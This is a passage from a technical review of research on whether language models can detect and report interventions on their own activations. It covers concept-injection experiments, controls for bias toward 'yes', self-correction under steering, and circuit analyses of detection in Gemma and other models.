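The main objection to these experiments is that an injection might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. The model would then seem to detect injections even if it had no information about its own state. A zero false positive rate doesn't rule this out, because false positives are measured on trials without an injection, where this bias would be absent.

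As a control, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" Opus 4.1 did not answer "yes" more often. Lederman and Mahowald ran a similar control on their two models and found little change on most questions. One exception was "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", to which Qwen answered "yes" in 22.7% of steered trials.

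Smaller models can fail this test. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, injected concepts into Llama 3.1 8B and compared the scores of "Yes" and "No" before the model answered. For each question, they calculated how much the injection changed the gap between the two:

Δ = (score of "Yes" − score of "No") with injection − (score of "Yes" − score of "No") without injection

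If the model detected injections, Δ would be larger for the question about an injected thought than for factual questions with the answer "no". Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two values were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.999 and an average difference of −0.006, which is indistinguishable from zero. A general shift towards "yes" therefore explained the whole effect.

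*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports what appears to be the same experiment in more detail, so the two papers are not independent evidence. At the first layer and the highest strength, the injection raised the gap by 3.19 for the detection question and 3.22 for the factual ones. The gap had started at −3.96, so even this injection left "No" ahead on average. Counting any rise above the starting level as a detection would still have given the model 97.3% accuracy.

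Measuring scores also avoids a weakness in controls that count answers. If a model gives "no" a very high probability, an injection can raise the score for "yes" substantially without changing the answer. Suppose an injection raises the score for "yes" by 4 relative to "no". If the probability of "yes" was 0.01%, it rises only to about 0.5%, which a count of answers would probably miss. If it was 10%, the same injection raises it to about 86%. Control questions about breathing underwater could therefore miss a bias that strongly affects questions where "no" starts with a lower probability.

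Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found signs of this. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, injections shifted the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on clear factual questions, but by up to 25.8 points on confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The largest shift on the injection question was 39.1 points, but in several conditions the probability shifted more on the confusing questions than on the injection question.

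The wording around a question also matters. Lederman and Mahowald kept Lindsey's set-up but replaced the injected thought with something the model could not truthfully report. They told Qwen3-235B that a researcher could give it the feeling of having hands and would do so on half of the trials. The model said it felt hands in 29% of cases when steered at layer 30 and strength 6. It answered "yes" in 16.3% of coherent trials when asked in the same way whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

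Both rates were lower than the rate for injected thoughts in the same layers. But they suggest that part of Qwen's apparent detection comes from being more willing to accept strange claims, which ordinary factual questions would not reveal.

Another control asked Qwen whether a researcher had injected a thought into a different model, whose conversation it could read. At many layers, the steered Qwen answered "yes" about as often as when asked about itself. At some early layers it answered "yes" much less often for the other model, and an earlier version of the paper treated this as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own state. Lederman and Mahowald then noticed that the prompt about the other model was longer. When they asked Qwen about itself in an equally long prompt, its detection rate at those layers also dropped, and they were no longer confident in that interpretation. When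 they used a short prompt about the other model, a gap between the two "yes" rates often remained, but it was smaller.

Still, there is evidence that a general push towards "yes" cannot explain all the results in the larger models. On factual questions, injection mostly shifted the middle layers of Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B further towards "no", the opposite of its effect on the detection question. Hahami and colleagues also accept that their objection may not apply to the much larger Claude models, where Lindsey found no rise in "yes" answers to the control questions.

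### Questions that a push towards "yes" cannot answer

Experiments can also ask questions that a bias towards "yes" would not help the model answer. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B ten sentences, injected a concept into the tokens of one, and asked for that sentence's number. They repeated this with the injection in each position, so a preference for particular numbers or sentences could not produce a high score. The model chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

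The researchers also injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger, then swapped the strengths and asked again. The model was right up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and it did better when the difference in strength was larger. So although the model had shown no sign of detection on the yes-or-no question, it could use information about where the injection was and how strong it was.

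Both abilities depended on injecting the concept in the first few layers, and accuracy was no better than chance for injections from about layer 15 onwards. Hahami and colleagues traced the signal after an injection at layer 2. All 32 attention heads in the next layer attended more to the affected sentence, and the correct number emerged gradually between layers 4 and 20. A later injection leaves fewer layers for this process. In Opus 4.1, by contrast, injections about two thirds of the way through the model worked best, so the two experiments may involve different mechanisms.

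The attention result also suggests a simpler explanation. An injection may make one sentence attract the most attention, and the model may choose that sentence's number. It would then give the right answer without representing that anyone had changed its activations. Researchers could test this by asking an unrelated question with the same numbered answers, such as which sentence mentions an animal, and checking whether the injection biases the model toward the same number.

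Hahami and colleagues extended these tests to six models in *Introspection Fine-Tuning*. When choosing among five sentences, where chance accuracy is 20%, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters reached about 65% accuracy under the best settings, and one with 8 billion reached 88%. The 1-billion-parameter model did no better than chance. Among Google's Gemma-4 models, accuracy at comparing injection strengths for abstract concepts rose from about 85% in the smallest model to 95% in the largest.

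These figures come from the most favourable layers and strengths. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama picked the right sentence out of ten only 16.8% of the time, averaged over all the settings tested.

The researchers then trained the models on examples of the sentence-location task, which raised the smallest Llama's average accuracy from 9.6% to 60.6%. A version that also learned to name the concept improved from 30.2% to 52.2% at comparing strengths, a task that was not in its training. The researchers describe this as generalisation, but 52.2% is close to the 50% that guessing would give. The training clearly taught the model to locate injections, but the evidence for a broader ability is weaker.

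### Injected thoughts and visible objects

The newest rates, from November 2026, are for open models that process both images and text. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) showed six such models a plain grey image while injecting one of 150 concepts. Each model had to report the main object it saw, whether there was an injected thought and what the thought was. A trial counted as a success only if the model detected the injection and named the concept without claiming to see it.

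Gemma-3-27B detected 44.7% of injections and succeeded fully in 34.7% of trials, with 3 false alarms in 972 trials without injection. Random vectors of the same relative strength never made the model report an injection. Injections also never made it answer "yes" to any of 100 unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no".

The researchers also tested whether steering alone could explain the correct names. They repeated the injections but asked the model for the first word that came to mind, without mentioning injected thoughts. Gemma-3-27B gave the exact concept word in 3.3% of these trials, compared with 31.3% when asked about an injected thought. This is some of the best evidence that naming can involve more than the injection making the model more likely to say the word. But the comparison depends on the wording of the prompts. Asking for the first word that comes to mind may favour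 common words, and asking about an injected thought may give the concept more chance to appear.

The other five models did not show this advantage. Qwen3-VL-8B detected 61.3% of injections but gave the exact word in only 3.3% of trials, less than its 8.7% under steering alone. LLaVA-1.5-7B reported 30.0% of concept injections but also 21.3% of random ones, and it did not follow the instructions for the steering-only test.

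The table lists the detection rates from written answers. The groups used different prompts, settings and grading rules, so the rates are not a ranking.

| Model | Results published | Reported an injection | Also named the concept | False alarms without injection | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | October 2025 | Not given separately | About 20% | 0 of 100 | Lindsey |
| Qwen3-235B | 2026 | 3.6–53.9%, by layer | 1.3–13.9% | 0 of 30 | Lederman and Mahowald |
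| Llama 3.1 405B | 2026 | 4.3–31.7%, by layer | 0.7–12.9% | 0 of 50 | Lederman and Mahowald |
| Gemma-3-27B | November 2026 | 44.7% | 34.7% | 3 of 972 | Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | November 2026 | 61.3% | 4.7% | 0 of 151 | Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | November 2026 | 28.0% | 10.0% | 0 of 51 | Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | November 2026 | 30.0% | 6.7% | 28 of 151 | Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues |

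Even Gemma-3-27B often mistook an injected concept for something in the image. At the strength used for the main results, it claimed to see the concept in 22.7% of trials with the blank image. Doubling the strength raised this to 51%. A stronger injection can therefore make a model describe an object that isn't there rather than report an injected thought.

Detection also fell, from 44.7% to 15.3%, when the image showed an object unrelated to the injected concept, and full success fell from 34.7% to 2.7%. With a reworded prompt and no injection, the model reported an injected thought for 93% of images that showed an object. The "thoughts" were associations with the object, such as "temptation" for an apple. The near-absence of false alarms under the original prompt therefore did not carry over to the reworded one.

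Models may more easily keep text separate from an injected concept. Lindsey injected a concept while Claude models read an unrelated sentence. The models could often both name the concept when asked what word they thought about and repeat the sentence exactly when asked to copy it. Lindsey also tested whether models would disown a word forced into their answer.

### Detecting an injection or just something unusual

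A model might answer "yes" because its state is unusual, without any information about the cause. Lindsey's main experiment can't distinguish this from detecting the injection itself, because the model's state is unusual on exactly the trials where its activations have been altered. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a condition in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept but nobody changed its activations. Four open models often reported these cases as injections, even when the researchers told them to distinguish the prompt's influence from an injection.

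Singh and colleagues conclude that the models detect that something is unusual, but that there is no evidence they monitor their own activations. They compare the models to a simple program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of an activation vector passes a threshold. Such a program could detect injections reliably without representing anything about its own state. The results from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B fit this view, since that model reported altered weights as readily as injected thoughts.

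This objection is narrower than the one about a push towards "yes". It is that the models can respond to a real disturbance but cannot identify its source. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also claim no more than this, and *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (August 2026) describes detection as far more reliable than identification.

Lindsey had also proposed an anomaly detector as one possible mechanism, but added that it may cover only certain directions, because models notice some concepts much more readily than others. The detector would also have to account for the prompt, since normal activity depends on the text. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces detection in Gemma-3-27B to a circuit in which some features suppress others that make the model answer "no" by default.

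## Tests of whether models correct themselves without being asked

In the injection experiments, researchers asked the model directly whether it noticed anything, which can prompt an answer it would not otherwise give. A harder test is to disturb the model during an ordinary task and see whether it reacts without being asked.

### Pushing a model off topic

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, used 38 everyday requests, such as explaining how to add fractions or fold a fitted sheet. While the model answered, they raised an SAE feature unrelated to the request. They left out features for abstract topics such as diplomacy, because it is easier to recognise when an answer drifts into a concrete topic such as Hawaiian tourism. They set the strength separately for each feature so that the model's first attempt would score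 about 30 out of 100.

Another model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each answer into attempts wherever it found an explicit restart, such as "wait, that's not right", and scored each one. A restart counted as successful if the last attempt scored higher than the first. The researchers call this kind of recovery endogenous steering resistance.

In one example, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain how to calculate probability while amplifying a feature for body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75. The feature was still amplified during the second attempt, which contained a stray reference to Snell's law, from optics.

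Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers and did so successfully in 3.8%, so about half of its restarts helped. There were no restarts in 7,892 unsteered trials, which is strong evidence that steering caused them. The effect does not depend on SAE features, because steering with directions computed from Wikipedia article titles produced successful restarts in 3.6% of 278 answers.

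The other four models, Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, restarted successfully in less than 1% of answers. Llama-3.3-70B was the largest of the five, but it also differs from the others in architecture or training, so size may not explain the difference. The measure also misses answers that gradually return to the question without an explicit restart.

These rates partly reflect settings that favour the effect. The SAE came from layer 50 of Llama-3.3-70B, but McKenzie and colleagues steered at layer 33 because the recoveries were clearer there. In a separate test of ten strengths, restarts were most common slightly below the usual strength. Weaker steering had little effect, and stronger steering made the model repeat itself.

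Adding an instruction to the prompt had a much larger effect than any of these settings. When Llama-3.3-70B was told to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, restarts rose from 7.4% to 31.7% and successful restarts from 3.8% to 14.8%. The share of restarts that succeeded stayed at about half. The instruction may have made the model detect drift more often, or only made it more likely to write phrases like "wait".

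Training Llama-3.1-8B on invented answers that go off topic and then include a correction had a similar effect. The model restarted its answers more often afterwards, but its restarts were no more successful than before.

### Reading the text or sensing the disturbance

As in the injection experiments, a steered model could be reacting to the altered activations or to the odd text it has just written.

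To separate these explanations, McKenzie and colleagues took the openings of off-topic answers that the model had written under steering, placed each at the start of a new answer, and let the model continue without steering. Text inserted into a model's own answer is called a prefill.

| Condition | Answers | Restarted | Restarts that improved the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, 500 characters of off-topic text | 200 | 7.0% | About 95% |
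| No steering, 1,100 characters | 192 | 13.5% | About 95% |
| No steering, 1,500 characters | 177 | 11.3% | About 95% |
| No steering, 2,000 characters | 109 | 11.9% | About 95% |
| Steering throughout, same requests, no prefill | Not given | 2–3% | About 50% |

The unsteered model restarted more often than the steered one, even though it had no disturbance to detect. Reading the text is therefore enough to trigger a restart. Steering seems to make the model less likely both to restart and to give a better answer afterwards.

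The size of the gap is less certain. The researchers needed long off-topic passages to copy from, so they chose requests where the model had not corrected itself early. This lowered the steered rate to 2–3%, from 7.4% in the main experiment. The unsteered model still restarted about as often as the higher figure, or more often. But it continued the irrelevant text in at least 86% of cases, so reading an obvious problem is far from a reliable trigger for self-correction.

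The second control tests why the model stays on topic after a restart, even though the steering is still pushing it towards the wrong topic. The text may again be the explanation, because a model that has written a few sentences about probability will tend to write more about probability. To test this on 447 recoveries, McKenzie and colleagues gave the steered model an on-topic passage of matching length, let it continue and scored the continuation.

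With steering and no supplied passage, the average score was 8.7. With the passage it was 30.4, and the text the model wrote after its own restarts scored 54.5. The supplied passage accounts for 21.7 of the 45.8 points gained, or a little under half. The researchers mainly seek to explain the remainder, because it suggests that something besides recent on-topic text helps the model resist the steering.

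There are two reasons for caution about that remainder. First, the paper counts a restart as a recovery only if it improved the score, so 54.5 is an average over successes, whereas the continuations from supplied text include any failures. Second, the model's own restarts follow a failed attempt and a phrase such as "I made a mistake", and this text makes a proper answer more likely. The control rules out on-topic text as the full explanation, but everything the model had written could still explain the remainder.

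### The features behind the restarts

McKenzie and colleagues also looked for features that contribute to restarting. They took one normal answer to each of the 38 requests, shuffled the answers so that each followed the wrong request, and searched for features whose activity differed between the matched and mismatched pairs. They found 26 and clamped them to zero while steering the model as before. For comparison, they did the same with three sets of 26 random features that were active about as often and as strongly as the original 26.

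| Requests | Features clamped to zero | Answers | Restarted | Restarted successfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 38 | None | 4,877 | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Original 38 | The 26 features | 4,875 | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Original 38 | Matched random features | 14,450 | 7.9% | 4.2% |
| 20 new ones | None | 239 | 9.6% | 5.0% |
| 20 new ones | The 26 features | 238 | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| 20 new ones | 18 that are more active off topic | 239 | 5.4% | 3.3% |
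| 20 new ones | 8 that are less active off topic | 240 | 4.6% | 2.9% |

On the original requests, removing the 26 features cut restarts by a quarter, while removing random features did not reduce them. First attempts scored about the same in all three conditions, so the drop in restarts was not due to the model drifting less. The features therefore contribute to restarting, but most restarts still happened without them.

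The evidence from new requests is weaker. McKenzie and colleagues report that successful restarts fell by 30–45%, which fits the results for the two subsets. For all 26 features together, the rate fell from 5.0% to 3.8%, a reduction of 24%. With about 239 answers in each condition, that is a difference of roughly three answers.

An earlier version of the paper called these features "off-topic detectors". The researchers withdrew the name after reviewers objected, and their data support this change. Only 14 of the 26 features were significantly more active on off-topic text, and the model-generated labels range from "Hesitation and uncertainty markers" to "Document structure and formatting tokens". Removing the eight features that are less active on off-topic text reduced restarts at least as much as removing the other 18, although it should have had little effect if detecting off-topic text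 were what mattered.

In 146 successful recoveries, the 26 features were on average 4.4 times as active during the off-topic part as in answers that were right from the start, and their activity fell once the correction began. This pattern is consistent with an alarm, but it isn't conclusive either, because the comparison answers contained no off-topic text. The difference may reflect the irrelevant text or the steering, whether or not a correction followed. Steered answers that stayed off topic to the end would be a better comparison.

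All of these tests remove the features. Neither the paper nor its appendix reports raising them while the model was giving a good answer, which would show whether they can cause a false alarm. If the model continued its answer anyway, the features would more likely support a process that needs a real problem to start it. So far, the evidence that a raised signal can interrupt correct work comes mainly from the error direction in DeepSeek's small reasoning model.

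### Disowning a forced word

A model can also treat part of its own answer as a mistake because it doesn't match what came before. Lindsey tested this by giving a Claude model a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and telling it to name the word that came to mind. Lindsey then filled in the answer with a random word, such as "bread", and asked the model whether it had said that on purpose or by accident.

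The models usually said, correctly, that the word was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test with the direction for "bread" added to the activations at the tokens of the original sentence, before the forced word. The model often accepted "bread" as its own choice and made up a reason for it. In one case the reason was so strange that the model backed away from it partway through.

Injecting the matching concept reduced disavowals more than injecting an unrelated one, so a general disturbance is not enough to explain the change. Injecting the matching concept after the forced word, while the model read the follow-up question, had no similar effect. Lindsey also checked whether the models could still copy out the original sentence, in case the injection had overwritten it.

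The forced word works like a real fault, and the model's disavowal of it works like a correct alarm. The injection stops the disavowal even though "bread" is still as foreign to the conversation as before. Lindsey changed the earlier activations, which the model seems to compare with the word that followed, so that the two no longer conflicted. The DeepSeek experiment instead lowered an error direction.

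Lindsey suggests that certain attention heads could make this comparison by matching the word in the answer against the word the model had been about to produce. This mechanism is a guess, and a simpler explanation also fits the experiment. Adding "bread" to the model's activations may just make the sentence about the clock seem related to bread. The model would then judge "bread" a sensible response without using any record of what it had intended to say.

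Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the largest effect of the nine Claude models. In Opus 4.1, the injection worked best slightly past the middle of the model. It had no effect at the later layer where the model was best at detecting injected thoughts, so the two abilities probably rely on different parts of the model.

The test is also only partly unprompted. Nobody told the model about injections, but the follow-up question offers "an accident" as one of two answers. The test therefore measures whether the model will call a word an accident when given that option, which is easier than objecting to the word unprompted.

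### Making a model disown its own words

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) both silenced correct alarms and caused false ones in Llama-3.1-70B. They used eight pairs of prompts. Each pair had an open request, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and a specific one, in this case about haggis. The model had to answer and then report whether someone had prefilled the start of its answer.

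To cause a false alarm, the researchers let the model answer the open request freely, then replaced its stored values for the words of that request with those from the haggis request. They left the answer unchanged. The model then reported that its own words were a prefill. This happened in all eight pairs for at least one choice of when to make the swap.

To test whether the same swap could silence a correct alarm, they prefilled the answer to the open request with "Haggis is". In the five pairs where the model reliably detected short prefills, it gave "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 before the swap. After the swap, the probability fell below 0.01 in four pairs and to 0.16 in the fifth.

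G. and Lindsey interpret the stored values as the model's intention, which it compares with what it wrote. But those values come from the words of the request, so they also carry the request. After the swap, a model that had written about some other food would have an answer that does not fit a question about haggis, and it could call the answer foreign for that reason, without any memory of a plan. Either way, the model wrote the text itself, and the false alarm comes from a mismatch that the researchers created.

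The swap worked even when researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the model gave its verdict. The model therefore seems to make the comparison when it has to report on its answer. This may be one reason models can identify foreign text when asked but seldom interrupt themselves over it.

G. and Lindsey found directions that track another signal, surprise, which is how unlikely the model had rated the token it has just read. Steering towards high surprise made the model less certain about the next token, and steering towards low surprise made it more certain. To test whether the verdict depends on the same signal, they kept only the part of the swap's effect that lies along the directions for surprise and uncertainty. This did not change the verdict, but the rest of the effect was enough to flip it. Raising the surprise signal can therefore change how the model writes,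 but the verdict in this test depended on something else.

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text that argued against a model's usual preferences, for example in favour of blockbuster games when it normally chose indie games. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9–35% of these insertions as foreign, depending on where the text went, and it never disowned unaltered text. In 32–40% of trials, the model either flagged the text or departed from it, but not both. It often returned to its usual answer without reporting that the text was not its own, so counting only explicit reports would miss these corrections.

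### The same error from the model and from the user

The forced word and the inserted opinions clash with what the model would otherwise have said. A wrong step in a calculation is harder to notice and matters more in practice. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) measured how often models correct such an error in their own answer and how often they correct the identical error in the user's message.

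For example, one question about 1 + 1 is followed by "The answer is 3." The model explained that the answer is 2 when this sentence was in the user's message, but stopped without correcting it when the sentence was in its own answer.

Tsui tested 14 open models that had no reasoning training on three sets of problems. The easiest, SCLI5, has questions like the one above. GSM8K-SC has school mathematics problems with an error planted in the working, and PRM800K-SC has real errors from solutions written by language models. The table shows how often the models reached the right answer despite the error, averaged over all 14.

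| Problems | Number | Error in the model's answer | Same, with "Wait" added after it | Error in the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 286 | 49.9% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| GSM8K-SC | 1,313 | 18.3% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
| PRM800K-SC | 448 | 20.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

Tsui summarises the gap as a blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's answer) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

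A blind spot of 0% means that the source of an error makes no difference, and 100% means that the model never recovers from an error in its own answer. The averages for GSM8K-SC give 1 − 18.3/88.1 ≈ 79%. The average across all models and problem sets was 64.5%. Llama-3.3-70B, which sometimes recovered from off-topic steering, had a blind spot of 69% on GSM8K-SC, so a model that can return to the topic may still miss a wrong step in its own answer.

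The models clearly knew how to fix most of these errors, since they fixed them when they appeared in the user's message. They usually failed to correct their own errors because they didn't start a correction. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this blind spot by 89.3%.

Whose error it is may not explain the whole gap, because a user's message calls for a reply, whereas a model that has just completed an answer can reasonably stop. Tsui accepts that the design cannot separate the speaker's role from the error's position in the conversation. But *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), which used a different method, also found that models treat their own outputs more leniently. They rated identical outputs as more correct and less harmful when the outputs were presented as their own, and longer reasoning did not remove the bias.

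Tsui also found that steering can make a model treat its own error more like a user's. Tsui computed a direction for the speaker's role by subtracting the average activations for errors in the user's message from those for errors in the model's answer. Pushing Llama-3.1-8B's activations against this direction at the last token of its own error raised its accuracy on GSM8K-SC from 1.9% to 31.4%, while a random push of the same size raised it to 2.8%. As the steering grew stronger, accuracy on the easiest problems peaked at 48.6% and then fell to 27.3%, and the model sometimes wrote the marker that opens a new reply, as though a user had made the error.

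The word "Wait" barely moved the activations along this direction, so it must trigger corrections in some other way. The two results suggest that a model can fail to correct an error it can recognise, and that researchers can prompt the correction by making the error seem to be someone else's or by supplying "Wait" as the correction's first word.

Training on text that contains corrections removes much of the blind spot. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning texts, almost none of them mathematical, and the blind spot shrank by 76.0%. Models with full reasoning training had little or no blind spot. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which DeepSeek made from Llama-3.3-70B, solved 91.6% of the GSM8K-SC problems when the error was in its own answer and 88.9% when it was in the user's message. Ordinary chat training data contain very few corrections, which would explain why the other models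 seldom correct themselves.

Planted errors are convenient for testing because the model can usually recognise them, but this also makes them unrepresentative of the errors models make themselves. Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3–10.8%, so they could have corrected at least that share on their own. They may be unable to recognise the rest from any source, in which case prompting with "Wait" would not help.

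## Circuit studies that separate detecting from responding

A model can correct an error in a user's message yet leave the same error in its own answer, so the failure often lies between recognising a problem and responding to it. To locate the failure, researchers have to trace the signal through the model's components. The most detailed study of this kind, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* by Macar, Yang and colleagues, traces how injecting a concept into Gemma-3-27B's activations leads the model to say that it detects an injected thought.

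The researchers used Lindsey's prompt and injected each of 500 concepts at layer 37 of the model's 62. Gemma reported an injection in 38.2% of trials on average, but it detected 55 of the concepts at least 90% of the time and 63 of them never. It always detected "garlic" and never "silk", "mirrors" or "irony". Without an injection, it made no false reports when the trial number in the prompt was from 1 to 10, the range the researchers used. When the number was changed to 30, it reliably reported a thought about apples.

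### More than a single "yes" direction

Macar's group injected the difference between two concept vectors and, separately, its exact opposite. In 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of easily detected concepts, the model reported an injection in both cases. This happened in only 3.2% of pairs of concepts that it rarely detected. Injections therefore do more than push the model towards "yes" along one direction, because in that case a vector and its opposite could not both produce a report.

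One direction, which separates easily detected concepts from rarely detected ones, carried a good part of the signal. When the researchers swapped the vectors' components along it between the two groups, detection of the easy concepts fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. When they kept those components and swapped the rest of each vector, detection fell to 44.4%, so the rest mattered almost as much.

The researchers then looked for the layers that turn the disturbance into an answer. They replaced each MLP's output with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing the output of the layer 45 MLP had the largest effect, lowering detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. That MLP was also the only component whose output significantly raised detection when they copied it from an injected run into a clean one. Replacing the output of whole attention layers changed little.

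### Evidence features and gate features

To see what happens inside the MLPs, the researchers used transcoders. Two groups of features stood out.

Evidence features, which the paper calls "evidence carriers", become more active as the injection gets stronger. Each responds mainly to disturbances in a particular direction. Some are specific to a subject, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite", and others respond to general elements of text, such as interjections. There are hundreds of thousands of them, concentrated in the layers just after the injection.

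Gate features, by contrast, are most active when nothing has been injected, and they push the next word towards "No". Their activity falls as the injection gets stronger, even if the researchers reverse the injected vector. In ordinary text, the most important gate feature responds to words that come just before an emphatic "no", as in "a resounding NO". The gate features are in layers 45 to 61, so they can combine signals from the evidence features in earlier layers.

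The researchers checked this link by resetting the evidence features to their no-injection values while leaving the injection on. For six example concepts, this roughly doubled the main gate feature's activity, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950. Resetting features only weakly connected to the gate barely changed it. The evidence features therefore keep the gate's activity down during an injection. Injecting concepts that the model rarely detected also lowered the gate's activity, but by less. This suggests that the model often misses an injection because the evidence is too weak rather than absent.

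### Changing the gates directly

The strongest evidence comes from experiments that change the gate features but leave the injection in place. On 100 randomly chosen concepts, the model detected 39.5% of injections. When the researchers reset up to 200 gate features to their no-injection values, detection fell to 10.1%. The injected concept was still in the activations, but the model more often gave its default answer, "No".

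The injection had lowered the gates, and the researchers raised them again. The paper calls this "ablation", which is easy to misread as setting the gates to zero. Zeroing them should make "Yes" more likely, because they promote "No".

They also copied the lowered gate values into runs with no injection, and the model falsely reported an injected thought in up to 25.1% of cases. This rate is well below 39.5%, so the gates carry much of the detection signal but not all of it.

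The researchers took the 200 features that most strongly promote the answer "Yes" and, in runs without an injection, set them to the values they reach during one. This caused almost no false alarms. Resetting the same features during an injection made no meaningful difference either. Judging by their labels, several of these features respond to surprise interjections, which makes them look like good candidates for an alarm. The experiment used only values that the features reach during injections, so activating them much more strongly might still have produced a "Yes".

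Individual evidence features also had little effect. Resetting about 441,000 of them gradually lowered detection from 38.6% to 13.8%, a smaller drop than resetting fewer than 200 gates produced. Copying all the evidence features into clean runs raised detection to only about 10.5%.

Resetting the gates reduced the model's reports of detection more than its ability to name the concept. When the researchers began the model's answer with a claim of detection and let it fill in the concept, it named the right one in 57.7% of cases with the gates left alone and 46.2% with the gates reset.

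The results come mainly from one model, and another language model judged its answers. They also don't settle whether the model represents its own state. Singh and colleagues object that a model may respond to an anomaly without such a representation, and a circuit that adds up many small irregularities is consistent with that objection.

### A toy example

A simplified model with invented numbers shows how this kind of circuit can ignore a strong signal and respond to many weak ones. Suppose that

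gate = 10 − total evidence

and that the model says "yes" only when the gate is below 3. The total evidence must therefore exceed 7.

| Intervention in the toy model | Total evidence | Gate | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | No |
| Raise one detector to 2 | 2 | 8 | No |
| Raise twenty detectors to 0.4 each | 8 | 2 | Yes |
| Raise the same twenty, then reset the gate to 10 | 8 | 10 | No |
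| Leave the detectors alone and set the gate to 2 | 0 | 2 | Yes |

The effect of raising one detector depends on how active the others are. A detector raised to 2 on its own is five times as active as any of the twenty, but the answer stays the same. A researcher who tested only that detector might conclude that it has no role in the answer. Yet if nineteen others were already at 0.36 each, for a total of 6.84, raising the same detector from 0 to 2 would change the answer to "yes".

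The last two rows correspond to the gate experiments in Gemma. Resetting the gate removes a correct report even though all the evidence is present. Lowering it causes a false report when there is no evidence. Gemma is more complicated because it has many gates, its answers vary between trials, and some of the signal takes other routes.

### How preference training creates a reliable "no"

The base version of Gemma-3-27B, before training as a chat model, has no useful detector of this kind. It reported an injection in 42.3% of clean trials and in about the same share of injected ones. The main gate feature also fell much less under injection than in the chat version. That comparison is somewhat biased against the base model, because the researchers analysed the base model with a transcoder trained on the chat version.

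Macar's group tested OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model whose developers have released a copy from each stage of training, to find out which stage makes the difference. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers, the model gave many false alarms. These disappeared only after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

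The researchers then ran their own versions of the training on 5,000 pairs. The table shows the detection rate minus the false alarm rate. A negative score means the model reported injections more often when there were none than when there were.

| Training added to the supervised model | Detection minus false alarms |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 points |
| Standard DPO | +14.4 points |
| DPO with preferred and rejected answers shuffled | +0.6 points |
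| DPO with preferred and rejected answers reversed | −21.8 points |
| Supervised training on the preferred answers alone | −13.5 points |

Training on the preferred answers alone did not help, so the contrast between better and worse answers seems necessary. The subject of the pairs mattered less. Multilingual data alone added 14.9 points, and safety data alone added 3.8. The benefit depended on the training settings and disappeared with a stronger penalty for departing from the original model.

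Macar and colleagues do not know why this contrast produces the gates. A plausible explanation is that preference training teaches a model to withhold unsupported claims, giving it a default "No" that evidence can overcome, while a model that says "yes" at random has no such default to suppress.

The same training may also make the default too strong. When the researchers removed the refusal direction from the chat version of Gemma, detection at a lower injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Removing random directions of matched size mostly did not improve detection. The gates still behaved as before, so the refusal direction must block reports at least partly through another mechanism. Training chat models on pairs that favoured affirming internal states over denying them also raised detection, with few extra false alarms, whereas training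 them to sound emotional raised false alarms sharply.

Adding one learned vector to the model's MLP output raised its detection rate for injections of new concepts by 74.7 percentage points, with no false alarms. But the model did not get better at detecting problems in general, and its accuracy on three tests of recognising fabricated content changed by between −3.0 and +0.9 points. It also became less likely to mention hints that had changed its answers, with the rate falling from 37.5% to 21.5% on one benchmark. The vector seems to have made the model more inclined to report injections, which were already leaving a signal.

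### A similar division in attention heads

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, found that whether a model reports a disturbance is separate from what it reports. They gave three models of 4 to 12 billion parameters a prompt with ten labelled tokens and injected a concept at one of the tokens or at none. The model had to answer with the label of the affected token or "none". The researchers read only the first word of the answer, so the model could not infer the injection from its own text.

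On average, the models located 44–66% of injections, compared with 10% for guessing. These rates are inflated because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best. When there was no injection, the models correctly answered "none" in 63–89% of trials. Llama 3.1 8B did worst, giving a false alarm in more than a third of these trials.

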